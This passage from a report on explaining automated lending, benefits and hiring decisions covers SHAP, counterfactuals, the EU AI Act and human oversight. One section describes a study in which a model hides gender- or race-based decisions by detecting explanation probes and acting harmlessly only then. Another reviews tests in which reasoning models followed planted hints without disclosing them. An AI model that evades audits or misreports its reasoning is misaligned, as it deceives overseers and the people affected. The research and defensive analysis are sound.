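If the applicant paid off her debts, her risk would fall by 21 points, from 35% to the 14% shown in the table, and the bank would lend to her. SHAP gives her debts a share of only 11.7 points because it splits the extra risk from combining debts with missed payments between the two facts, whereas paying off the debts removes all of that extra risk. A share therefore doesn't measure the effect of changing a fact. If she read it that way, she would expect her risk to fall only to 23.3%, still above the cut-off, and might not bother paying off the debts.

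The second mistake is to treat the shares as a property of her case alone, when they also depend on the comparison applicant. If that person also has high debts, the starting point becomes 8%, and replacing her debts with theirs changes nothing.

| Comparison applicant | D | M | J | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debts | 11.7 | 15.7 | 2.7 | 30 |
| High debts | 0 | 23.5 | 3.5 | 27 |

If the bank's letter gives two reasons, they are missed payments and debts under the first comparison, and missed payments and a short time in the job under the second. The second letter omits her debts, even though lower debts alone would have changed the decision. It includes her short time in the job, which wouldn't have changed the decision on its own. Yet both calculations are exact and describe the same model. Restricting the comparison to people the bank would accept doesn't help, since someone with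 high debts and neither of the other problems has a risk of only 8% and would be accepted.

A bank that uses a scorecard avoids the first problem. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent inputs, each share is the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's figure and the average. This is essentially the subtraction that the US commentary on Regulation B describes for scorecards. A scorecard adds no points for combinations of inputs, so changing the applicant's figure to the average would remove exactly that share from her total. The second problem remains because the commentary also lets the lender choose the comparison.

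### Counterfactual search

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for an automated decision to change. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan and would have got it with an income of £45,000. Wachter and her colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and find out what to change, and argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

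The search looks for the smallest change $v$ to the applicant's data $x$ that alters the decision $c$:

$$\min_{v}\ \|v\| \quad \text{such that} \quad c(x+v)\neq c(x)$$

The bank can start its explanation to the applicant by changing one fact at a time. Her risk would be 14% without high debts, 10% without missed payments and 30% without the short time in her job. Either of the first two changes would have got her the loan. Which of those two is smaller depends on how the bank measures distance.

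Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals instead of only the closest one. That seems right here, because she can act on her debts and may want to dispute the missed payments.

Software rarely completes the search for the smallest change that would alter a decision. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strong counterfactuals, which guarantee that no smaller change would alter the decision, from weak ones, which are nearby cases with a different result. Ordinary tools return weak ones, so a bank can truthfully tell an applicant that a given change would have altered the decision, but it shouldn't claim that no smaller change would have done so.

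### Hiding discrimination from LIME and SHAP

The altered copies that LIME and SHAP use often contain combinations of facts that no real applicant has. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this difference to hide discrimination. They trained one model to tell real people's data from altered copies, then built a system that discriminated when the data looked real and gave harmless answers otherwise.

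The experiment used three datasets. For the 1,000 German loan applicants in one of them, the hidden, discriminatory model decided entirely by gender, and the harmless model used the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table shows how often the harmless fact replaced the real one as the main reason in the explanation, and how often the system still made the discriminatory model's decisions while fooling SHAP.

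| Dataset | Real basis for decisions | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Decisions kept when fooling SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |

LIME was easier to fool than SHAP because the system could do it without changing any decisions. Fooling SHAP on the German data required changing one decision in five, which partly defeats the purpose. SHAP was also harder to fool when Slack and colleagues used two harmless facts instead of one, and the attack's success rate fell to 67% for COMPAS and 71% for the crime data. The German figures come from a test set of only about 100 people.

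The experiment involved deliberate fraud, so it shows what a dishonest bank could do, not how often banks do it. A supervisor could also have caught the fraud without any explanation method, because a model that decides entirely by gender produces completely different approval rates for men and women. A supervisor that does use an explanation method should avoid announcing which one. Systems built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, although some built to fool SHAP also fooled LIME.

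### Disagreement between honest methods

An honest bank can also get conflicting explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods on two tabular datasets (COMPAS and German Credit), a set of news articles and a set of photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 inputs, compared with seven in COMPAS.

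Seven inputs have only 128 combinations, so Krishna and colleagues could calculate the Shapley values for COMPAS exactly. The methods still disagreed, so sampling errors in SHAP can't be the whole cause. A better explanation is that the methods measure different things. For the applicant, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives 19.2 points to debts and SHAP gives 11.7, although both figures are calculated correctly.

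These results probably overstate the problem for a bank that uses boosted trees. Four of the six methods need gradients (rates of change), which tree models don't have, so only LIME and Kernel SHAP would apply. The methods also disagreed about logistic regression, but overall no more than they did about the neural network. A bank with a readable model can look at the formula to see why two methods differ.

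How practitioners deal with disagreement between explanations is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often encountered it. In a separate online study, 12 of only 14 people (86%) either used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know what to do. When participants saw two conflicting explanations, some chose the one that best matched their intuition. A bank that did the same would give applicants the reasons its staff expected, even if the model had based its decision on something else.

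*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more often. A bank would then have fewer conflicting explanations to account for, but two methods can still give the same wrong reason for a decision.

### When the bank and the applicant want different things

Several conflicting explanations can help a developer find errors in a model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a refused loan is different because the bank would like an explanation that nobody can challenge and has many to choose from. On the German Credit data, an ordinary black box had more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for boosted trees also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision.

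Bordt and colleagues also show, using invented data on two groups of people, that changing the reference group can shift almost all of the attribution from one input to another. The disappearance of the applicant's debts from the explanation is a smaller example of the same effect. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason, and that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly.

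This is good advice for a supervisor, but it doesn't help the applicant, who can't query the model and has a legal right to reasons. The claim that there is no true reason also goes too far. There may be no single correct way to divide 30 points among three facts, but in this model high debts and missed payments were much worse in combination, whichever attribution method is used. The 100 counterfactuals can all be true as well, but a supervisor should worry that the bank can mention only the ones that don't invite a complaint.

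Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research testing this where the parties' interests conflict. A bank that uses a scorecard still chooses which facts go into it and which comparison to use, but it can't change the points for one applicant without changing them for everyone.

### How much one explanation reveals

Günther and colleagues make a more general objection, which applies even when the bank is honest and calculates everything perfectly. They start with the set of all models that the bank might be using, then keep only those that give the applicant the score she got. An explanation is "informative" if keeping only the models that would also produce that explanation leaves a less complex set:

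$$R(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

$R$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. If $R$ doesn't fall, the applicant has learned almost nothing from the explanation about how the model treats other cases.

The results depend on what she already knows about the model. SHAP shares and weak counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but they become informative if she knows that the depth has a limit. Strong counterfactuals are informative in either case, because they guarantee the same decision for everyone within a certain distance of her. The bank could also help by vouching that the explanation changes little for similar applicants.

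SHAP can be uninformative even for a generalised additive model, if the model's curves can be arbitrarily jagged. A bank with such a model can reduce this problem by printing the curves. A bank with a readable model therefore loses much of its advantage if it sends only SHAP shares instead of showing the model itself.

For example, a rejected applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with debts of 38% of her income, and then pay them down to 36%. A model with no constraint on how it treats debt might still refuse her. The bank can rule this out by training its boosted trees with the constraint that lower debts never raise the predicted risk, and it can tell her about the constraint. The counterfactual then also covers every figure below 38%, provided that the rest of her data and the model stay the same.

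Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local methods in their current form would be appropriate under the AI Act, but their theorems don't quite establish that these methods are inappropriate. Article 86 concerns the main elements of one decision, and a person can learn what counted against her without learning how the model treats anyone else. Günther and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that nobody can judge an explanation method one case at a time. Their reply is a strong argument about how to test a method, but it is weaker on what an applicant needs to know. Real boosted-tree models also have a limited number of trees of limited depth, and the theory doesn't yet measure how much an explanation reveals about a model whose complexity is high but limited.

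### Exact shares, fixed comparisons and checked counterfactuals

A bank can answer some of these criticisms by limiting its own choices. The easiest step is to compute the shares exactly. TreeSHAP gives the same shares every time for the same model and comparison data, so the reasons in a letter don't depend on a random sample. Exact computation wouldn't stop the attack by Slack and colleagues, because their system behaves differently on artificial data and the calculation would include that behaviour.

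The bank can also fix the comparison in advance, use it for every applicant and name it in the letter. Sarpong and Commey call the comparison a baseline, and argue that dependence on it is a failure only if people hide which baseline they used or present the result as the only possible one. That is reasonable, but a bank that discloses its baseline can still choose a convenient one. It would be better for supervisors to prescribe the baseline, for example an applicant with low debts, no missed payments and a long time in the same job. Every fact that raised a person's risk could then appear among the reasons.

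The strongest reply is a counterfactual that the bank has checked by running the changed data through its real model and cut-off. Its truth doesn't depend on whether attributions are reliable, but it holds only for that version of the model. The German Credit result suggests that many counterfactuals would fail if the bank replaced its boosted trees with another model, so the bank's letter should describe what would have happened and not promise a loan next year.

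### Ten methods scored against the AI Act

A bank might prefer to look up which explanation method best fits the law. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul scored ten methods against Articles 11, 13, 14 and 86. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability, resistance to manipulation and using few features. They weighted each property by how strongly they thought the article required it: 1 if mandatory, 0.75 if preferable and 0.5 if partly required. They excluded methods of the wrong kind for an article, such as purely global methods for Article 86.

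SHAP scored highest for every article. Under Article 86 it scored 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which explains a decision with a short if-then rule, scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build a set of rules, scored 0.67. Applying the same formula to the published ratings gives 0.67 for DiCE, a counterfactual method, and 0.40 for LIME.

The ratings are judgments. ChatGPT-4o produced the first estimates, and Sovrano and colleagues checked them against the literature and changed every one. The rankings held when the researchers varied the legal weights, but they didn't report a similar test for the ratings. SHAP would still lead under Article 86 if any one of its ratings were cut by a point, but a change that small could reorder the methods below it. SHAP's 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation looks too high given the experiments by Slack and colleagues, and its top ratings for faithfulness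 assume that its values are calculated exactly.

Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score doesn't prove compliance. The ratings are relative, so SHAP could be the best of the ten and still inadequate, which is roughly what Günther and colleagues believe. More importantly for a bank choosing a model, the ranking excludes interpretable models that make the predictions themselves. Decision trees appear only as approximations of a black box, and they get the lowest mark for stability in that role. The study can therefore help a bank choose an explanation method for its boosted trees, but it doesn't show whether boosted trees with SHAP meet the Act better or worse than a scorecard would.

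### Testing faithfulness and stability

No ranking can show that a method works for a particular model, so the bank has to test the method on its own model. Sarpong and Commey describe a range of tests, and most of those in the table adapt theirs to lending. The bank should run the tests in the table on a large sample of past refusals before it sends any letters, and again whenever it retrains the model.

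| Test | What the bank does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Replaces the facts with the largest shares first | The risk falls no faster than in a random order |
| Infidelity | Compares the changes the shares predict with the real ones | Large gaps |
| Repetition | Runs the method again with new random samples | The main reasons change |
| Sensitivity | Alters the data very slightly | The reasons change although the score hardly does |
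| Randomisation | Retrains the model on shuffled outcomes | The reasons stay the same |
| Planted reason | Explains a test model whose decisive fact it knows | The explanation misses that fact |

The SHAP shares do well in the deletion test. Replacing the applicant's missed payments, then her debts, then her short time in the job lowers the risk from 35% to 10%, then 6%, then 5%. If a method wrongly ranked the three in reverse, the risk would fall more slowly, to 30%, then 12%, then 5%.

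The results are less favorable on the infidelity test, which measures the average squared gap between the change in risk that the shares predict and the change that the model produces. The table compares exact SHAP shares with the narrowest of the LIME versions above.

| Facts replaced | Real fall in risk | SHAP predicts | LIME predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 21 | 11.7 | 19.2 |
| M | 25 | 15.7 | 23.2 |
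| J | 5 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| All three | 30 | 30 | 46.9 |

LIME is far better for single changes and SHAP for replacing everything at once, so a bank could make either method look more faithful by choosing which changes to test. Sarpong and Commey report the same problem in the research literature, where a method that ranks first on one measure often ranks last on another. They advise using several measures and reporting where the results conflict. For a letter that an applicant will use to decide what to change, the bank should give most weight to single changes.

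SHAP's shares always add up to the gap in the prediction, even in the version where the applicant's debts disappeared. A vendor therefore cannot prove that an explanation is faithful by showing that the total is correct.

Deletion tests can also mislead when they create applicants who couldn't exist, such as someone with high monthly repayments and no debt. The model may give such a case an odd score because its training data included nothing like it. Researchers can avoid this by removing the input and retraining the model, but that takes a lot of computing and tests a new model rather than the one that refused the applicant.

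The randomisation test detects explanations that depend on the data but hardly at all on what the model has learned. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels, and found the SHAP explanations hard to tell apart. If a bank shuffled which borrowers had defaulted and retrained its model, and its letters still gave much the same reasons, nobody should rely on those reasons. Passing the test is only weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong.

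Instability is harder to interpret, because it can come from the explanation method or from the model. If the reasons change when the bank repeats the calculation on identical data, the method is at fault, and a larger sample or an exact calculation may fix it. But if they change when an applicant's debts go from 39.9% to 40.1% of her income, the explanation may be accurate and the model may have a sharp step there, as a scorecard with a threshold at 40% would. The bank can check for a step by plotting the model's score as debts rise and everything else stays fixed.

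The bank has to set its own limits for failures and should write them down before it sees the results. It can also check each letter automatically by replacing every fact in turn and comparing the effects with the reasons given. In the version with the high-debt comparison, this check would show that replacing the applicant's debts alone would have changed the decision, although the letter never mentions them. The bank should then hold the letter and correct the reasons. If this happens often, the comparison or the method is probably at fault, and the bank should fix it before using the model to refuse anyone else.

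## Explaining a decision made with a language model

Scorecards and boosted trees use a fixed list of facts, such as debts and missed payments. A language model can read a whole case file or CV and write a recommendation. This makes it useful for appeals, job applications and other decisions that depend on documents, but it also makes its recommendations much harder to explain than a credit score.

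### A benefits appeal and a job application

Nevada's employment agency has bought a Google tool to help decide appeals over unemployment benefits. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the software compares the transcript of a hearing with the law and relevant earlier cases and recommends a decision. An official called a referee then checks the findings and the legal provisions. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that the state planned to connect an existing Google model to a database of Nevada's unemployment law and past appeals.

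The Nevada agency had wanted to use the AI tool for unemployment appeals since summer 2024, but disappointing accuracy delayed it, and some legislators worry about its transparency (The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*). By March 2026 the agency was rolling it out at a total cost of $2.6 million, according to an Associated Press report in Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026).

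Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, describes tests of two AI recruitment platforms that score CVs. The same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, even though they lacked obvious information, and the platforms explained little or nothing about how they scored the text. Whatever kind of model the platforms use, this inconsistency is a serious problem for anyone who has to explain a rejection. If a candidate's CV would have earned her an interview on the second attempt, nothing in it can explain why she was rejected on the first.

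### When a general-purpose model counts as high-risk

The European Commission has drafted a rule for AI systems marketed for almost any purpose. It applies particularly where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as they usually are for a capable language model. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes the rule as in effect a presumption that such systems are high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes those uses, and notes that many providers advertise their products for recruitment and public-sector decisions.

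DLA Piper also warns that an organisation that uses a general-purpose model for a high-risk task may take on a provider's obligations under Article 25. That seems to depend on what the vendor has said the system is for, because the article's rule on changing a system's purpose applies only if the system wasn't already high-risk. If the vendor clearly rules out hiring but an employer uses the model to rank CVs, the employer becomes the provider and has to document a model that it didn't build and probably can't inspect. If the vendor advertises the system for hiring, it is high-risk from the start and the employer appears to remain a deployer.

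The model's exact task matters too. The European Commission gives these examples, among others:

| What the AI system does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant someone unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's application for care benefits | High-risk |
| Answers factual questions about an applicant, such as her age | Exempt if the case handler reviews the information |
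| Summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits | Exempt if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports |
| Scores or ranks job applicants | High-risk |
| Organises the information in CVs into a searchable database | Exempt |
| Helps a candidate tailor her own CV to a vacancy | Not on the list of high-risk uses |

Nevada's tool would almost certainly be high-risk if an EU authority used it, because it recommends a result in an individual case. The exemption for summaries is the most doubtful. A summary that leaves out a diagnosis can affect the decision as much as a bad recommendation. A summary also saves a case handler little time if she still has to read the reports, so in a busy office she may well stop reading them.

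### Why neither route carries over

Nobody can read a language model as they would a scorecard, and post-hoc explanation is also harder. SHAP needs a list of inputs that it can switch on and off. If an employer treats each sentence of a 30-sentence CV as an input, there are more than a billion combinations, too many to try them all and calculate each sentence's share of the result exactly. Most of those combinations are also fragments that no candidate would send, and a sentence such as "I managed both of them" is unclear without the one before it.

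Counterfactuals work better because the employer can change a sentence, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes. But the smallest change that alters the recommendation may be a change of wording. *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026) reports a simulation in which language models rewrote real CVs to suit job postings. A single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences contained claims that the original CV didn't support. When those claims were removed or replaced, the rewrites still displaced more than a third of the original top five.

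The simulation ranked CVs by their similarity to the posting, which is simpler than asking a language model to judge them, so the effect could be larger or smaller with a language model. Still, a candidate who learns that different phrasing would have got her an interview has a true counterfactual explanation but learns nothing from it about her qualifications.

An employer can also ask the model why it rejected someone. The model will produce a clear answer, but it generates that answer as new text, and nothing guarantees that the text matches the calculation behind the rejection. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that in credit decisions an ungrounded explanation can be more persuasive than the correct one because it is so fluent. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found in tests on credit models that language models are better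 at putting reasons from an auditable method into words than at finding the reasons themselves. A bank could therefore let a language model draft its refusal letters, as long as the bank supplies the reasons and checks that the draft hasn't changed them.

In legal decisions such as Nevada's, a recommendation can contain good reasons that didn't cause it. The referee can check whether the cited provision exists and supports the result, but she can't tell from the text whether the model would have recommended the opposite if the claimant had spoken more formally at the hearing. Her check protects the claimant against legal errors, but not against irrelevant influences when the law would support either result.

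### Testing stated reasoning with planted hints

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a reason it supplies afterwards. Researchers have tested this by planting something that changes the answer and checking whether it appears in the reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the earlier work. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the final answer depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint only 25% of the time,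 and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

Young gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to the hinted answer, and used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hint more often.

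| Planted hint | Answers it changed | Reasoning disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question marks it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The two hints that models disclosed least also most resemble what a recruiter's file might contain. The first is like a note that the company rejected the candidate last year, and the second is like a remark from a senior manager.

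Some of these switches may have happened by chance, which would make the measured disclosure rate too low. This matters most for the first hint, because it changed so few answers. Reordering the answer options, with no other change, led to 186 switches, which gives a rough estimate of how many happen by chance. If 186 of the 650 switches were chance and none of those mentioned the hint, the true disclosure rate would be about 50%, which is still low.

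The rate also depends on what counts as disclosure. Young's second method, which counted any keyword match for the hint, gave 97.3% for the professor. So the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but acknowledged relying on the professor's opinion only about half the time. An employer could make the same omission by listing last year's rejection among the facts in the file without saying that the rejection decided the outcome.

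DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of hints in Young's test, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of disclosure, and the model itself may have changed, so the difference doesn't show that models are becoming more honest. All of this work used exam-style questions or puzzles, and disclosure rates in hiring could be quite different.

By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, which are the part users normally read. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% for reasoning and zero for final answers. A recruiter who sees only the final explanation may therefore miss an influence that appears in the reasoning, so an employer should insist on access to the reasoning and keep it with the decision record.

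*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this kind of test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also notes that a model may mention a hint only when checking its answer at the end, without having relied on it. The objection is reasonable as a point about whether written reasoning has any connection with the model's calculation, but it helps an employer much less. If last year's rejection changed the result, it was one of the main elements of the decision, and an explanation that omits it is inadequate even if the rest is accurate.

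Employers can run a similar test on their own systems by adding an irrelevant note to a sample of old applications, finding the cases in which the recommendation changes, and counting how many of the explanations for those cases cite the note as a reason. A low count would show that employers can't rely on the explanations, while a high count would be weaker evidence that they can, because explanations that cite an obvious note may still omit a subtler influence, such as the candidate's accent in a transcript.

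### What a model's internals can show

Before producing each word, a language model calculates long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers with access to these can train a probe, a small separate model that uses them to predict something, such as the language model's final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study that used probes to find "Reasoning Theater", in which models settle on an answer early but continue to write reasoning. Such a probe could show an employer that the written reasoning probably didn't produce a particular rejection, but it couldn't identify the real reasons.

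A probe might also show that the activations encode a candidate's sex, although her CV never states it. This would be a good reason to investigate, but a model can represent a fact without using it. Researchers can test whether it does by altering the relevant activations and running the model again. If the recommendation changes, the fact probably influenced it, unless the alteration disturbed something else.

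Both techniques require someone to decide in advance what to look for. They can test a suspicion about one decision, but they don't list the decision's main elements or show that nothing important is missing. An employer that rents a model through a cloud service usually can't see the activations. To find out whether sex or ethnic origin affects the model's output, the employer would learn more by changing the names and other clues in many CVs and comparing the results, which requires no access to the model's internals.

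### Letting the language model read and a scorecard decide

In a hybrid design, the language model only extracts facts from documents, and an interpretable model makes the decision. For example, the language model might answer ten yes-or-no questions about a CV, such as whether the candidate has a bookkeeping certificate or has managed staff. A scorecard gives points for each answer, and the employer interviews everyone who scores above a cut-off.

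Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) tested this design in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, on data that included FICO's credit records from the competition that Rudin's team entered. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, proposed ten yes-or-no questions as features and answered them for each borrower. A logistic regression then learned a weight for each answer. Over 15 rounds, the language model received the cases the regression got wrong and a list of useless features, and proposed replacements. One of the final features was whether a borrower was using more than 40% of the available revolving credit, which a credit officer can check against a credit report.

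| Task | Language model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (two classes) | 50.7% | 69.0% |
| Emotions in online comments (seven classes) | 38.7% | 41.0% |
| Subjects of news stories (four classes) | 89.7% | 81.3% |

On credit, the language model alone did no better than chance and labelled 81% of a balanced group as risky. But the comparison favours the hybrid, because its regression learned from 400 past borrowers in each trial, while the language model alone was given no examples. Butler and colleagues also converted the credit data from a table into text. A bank would normally train a logistic regression directly on the table's columns, which they didn't test. The hybrid's loss of more than eight percentage points on the news task should concern employers, because sorting documents by their content is closer to reading CVs than credit scoring is.

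With a hybrid, people can read some parts of the decision better than others:

| Part of the decision | What a person can check |
|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | The full list, though perhaps not why the language model proposed them |
| Answering them from the CV | Each answer against the text, but not how the model reached it |
| Weighing the answers | Every weight and the sum |
| Ignoring the rest of the CV | Nothing, unless someone reads the CV |

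Suppose a candidate's CV says that she "coordinated six volunteers", and the language model answers "no" to the question about managing staff. The scorecard deducts points and gives lack of management experience as the reason. That reason is arguably wrong about her, even though it accurately describes the calculation, but she can at least see the mistake and point to the sentence in her CV. With a single overall score, she wouldn't know that her management experience had been considered.

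This advantage disappears if the questions ask for judgments. A score for "leadership potential" has a readable label, but it brings an opaque judgment back into the scorecard. Butler and colleagues told their model to avoid features that need subjective judgment, and this is a sensible rule for employers too. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes another way to find questions, which is to show a language model pairs of documents and ask what distinguishes them. On artificial cover letters with known features, this method recovered more of the features than asking directly for a list.

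If the language model answers each of ten questions about a candidate correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, about 18% of candidates will have at least one wrong answer. Many of these errors won't change the result, but Butler and colleagues rightly recommend testing extraction separately from final accuracy. The employer can have people answer the same questions for a sample of CVs and check whether errors are more common for some groups, such as candidates who trained abroad.

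The hybrid is still subject to the AI Act's high-risk rules. Turning free text into structured data can be an exempt procedural task, but under the European Commission's draft, connected components are assessed as a whole if their joint output materially influences the decision. A hand-written scorecard would probably fall outside the Act by itself, but it would be part of a high-risk system if a language model supplied its facts.

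The employer should store the sentence each extracted answer came from, so that a recruiter can check the answer without searching the whole CV. It could also show candidates the ten answers and let them correct mistakes before the scorecard runs.

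## Setting up human oversight and checking that it works

However a bank or employer explains its decisions, it relies on somebody to notice when the model is wrong. The AI Act requires such human oversight for high-risk systems, and the OECD and NIST texts recommend it. In experiments, though, people often follow a machine's mistakes, and being able to read the model hasn't reliably helped them. A bank should therefore check whether its oversight works, as NIST's Playbook suggests.

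### What the system must let people do

Article 14 of the AI Act is mostly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the amended text, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. How much oversight is necessary depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The overseers must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples are invented.

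| Point | What overseers must be able to do | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The officer knows that the training data covered only salaried employees |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Her training includes cases in which colleagues accepted a wrong score |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She can see what raised an applicant's score |
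| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can approve a loan against the recommendation, or withdraw a refusal |
| (e) | Intervene in the system or stop it safely | A manager can switch the model off and send new applications to staff |

The type of model matters most for point (c), because a scorecard's points table can serve as the interpretation tool. It matters little for points (d) and (e), because an override button works the same way on any model.

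Point (b) requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, although VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) summarises it as preventing that bias. A vendor could formally comply by putting a warning in its manual, even if officers went on accepting every score. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine what it means to write this psychological concept into law, including how hard the duty is to enforce. An authority can check whether a warning exists much more easily than whether an officer had it in mind when making a decision.

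Article 14 requires people to check every decision only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Under Article 14 alone, a bank could therefore let software refuse applicants automatically while staff monitor the results and step in when something looks wrong.

### What the deployer must add

A vendor can supply an override function, but only the bank can decide who may use it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The 2026 amendment left this wording unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to people's health, safety or rights,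 they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the relevant authority.

A loan officer with the formal power to override any refusal will rarely use it if her manager has to countersign each time, or if her bonus falls whenever a borrower she approved this way defaults. The Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so it doesn't specifically prohibit these arrangements, but a bank would struggle to argue that this officer has the necessary authority.

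Support for human overseers has to include enough time to review each decision. An officer who reviews 120 recommended refusals in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, with no breaks. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece from before the Act's adoption, describes a far more extreme case from 2018, in which a self-driving car alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The car had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes, long enough for the driver to stop paying attention, and the driver could not have intervened in the time left, whatever authority they had.

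Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for concentrating on providers, which they say doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The criticism seems fair at least for context, because a vendor doesn't control the bank's workloads, targets or bonuses, yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the article on design. Article 26(2) can fill part of this gap if authorities read "support" broadly.

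Banks that comply with the governance rules in EU financial services law count as having met the duty to monitor the system, but not the duty to assign competent overseers.

### How this differs from the GDPR

The Uber and *SCHUFA* cases showed that whether a decision was "solely" automated under the GDPR depends largely on how people actually used the system's output. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act instead concern the human oversight that the system and the organisation make possible.

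A bank can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still break the GDPR. Suppose its well-trained officers are allowed to override any score but confirm every refusal within ten seconds. The bank may comply on paper with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, but an applicant could argue that software alone refused her. A bank that openly automates its refusals could comply with Article 14 by monitoring the model, but it would still need one of the GDPR's exceptions for solely automated decisions.

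A bank's override rate is hard to interpret by itself as evidence of meaningful human involvement, because officers should rarely override a model that is rarely wrong. Officers who override only 1% of refusals are clearly checking the model's decisions if they catch nine out of ten errors that the bank has planted as a test. If they catch only one in ten, the applicant has a good argument against the bank under the GDPR, and so does the authority under the AI Act.

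### The draft European standard

The duties may become more specific through prEN 18229-3, the draft harmonised standard on human oversight. The table of contents of CEN's draft lists three categories of measures:

- retrospective review, which for a bank might mean checking a sample of last month's refusals
- alert-triggered intervention, such as sending the self-employed carpenter's application to an officer before the software decides
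- continuous monitoring, such as watching the refusal rate during the day.

The draft has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. Other clauses cover reaction times, overload, and situations where people can't technically intervene in real time. One is called "Testing for automation bias", which suggests that the standard will go beyond the awareness of this bias mentioned in Article 14. That clause must be short, because the clauses before and after it begin on the same page. The headings don't show how to run the test or what result would be good enough.

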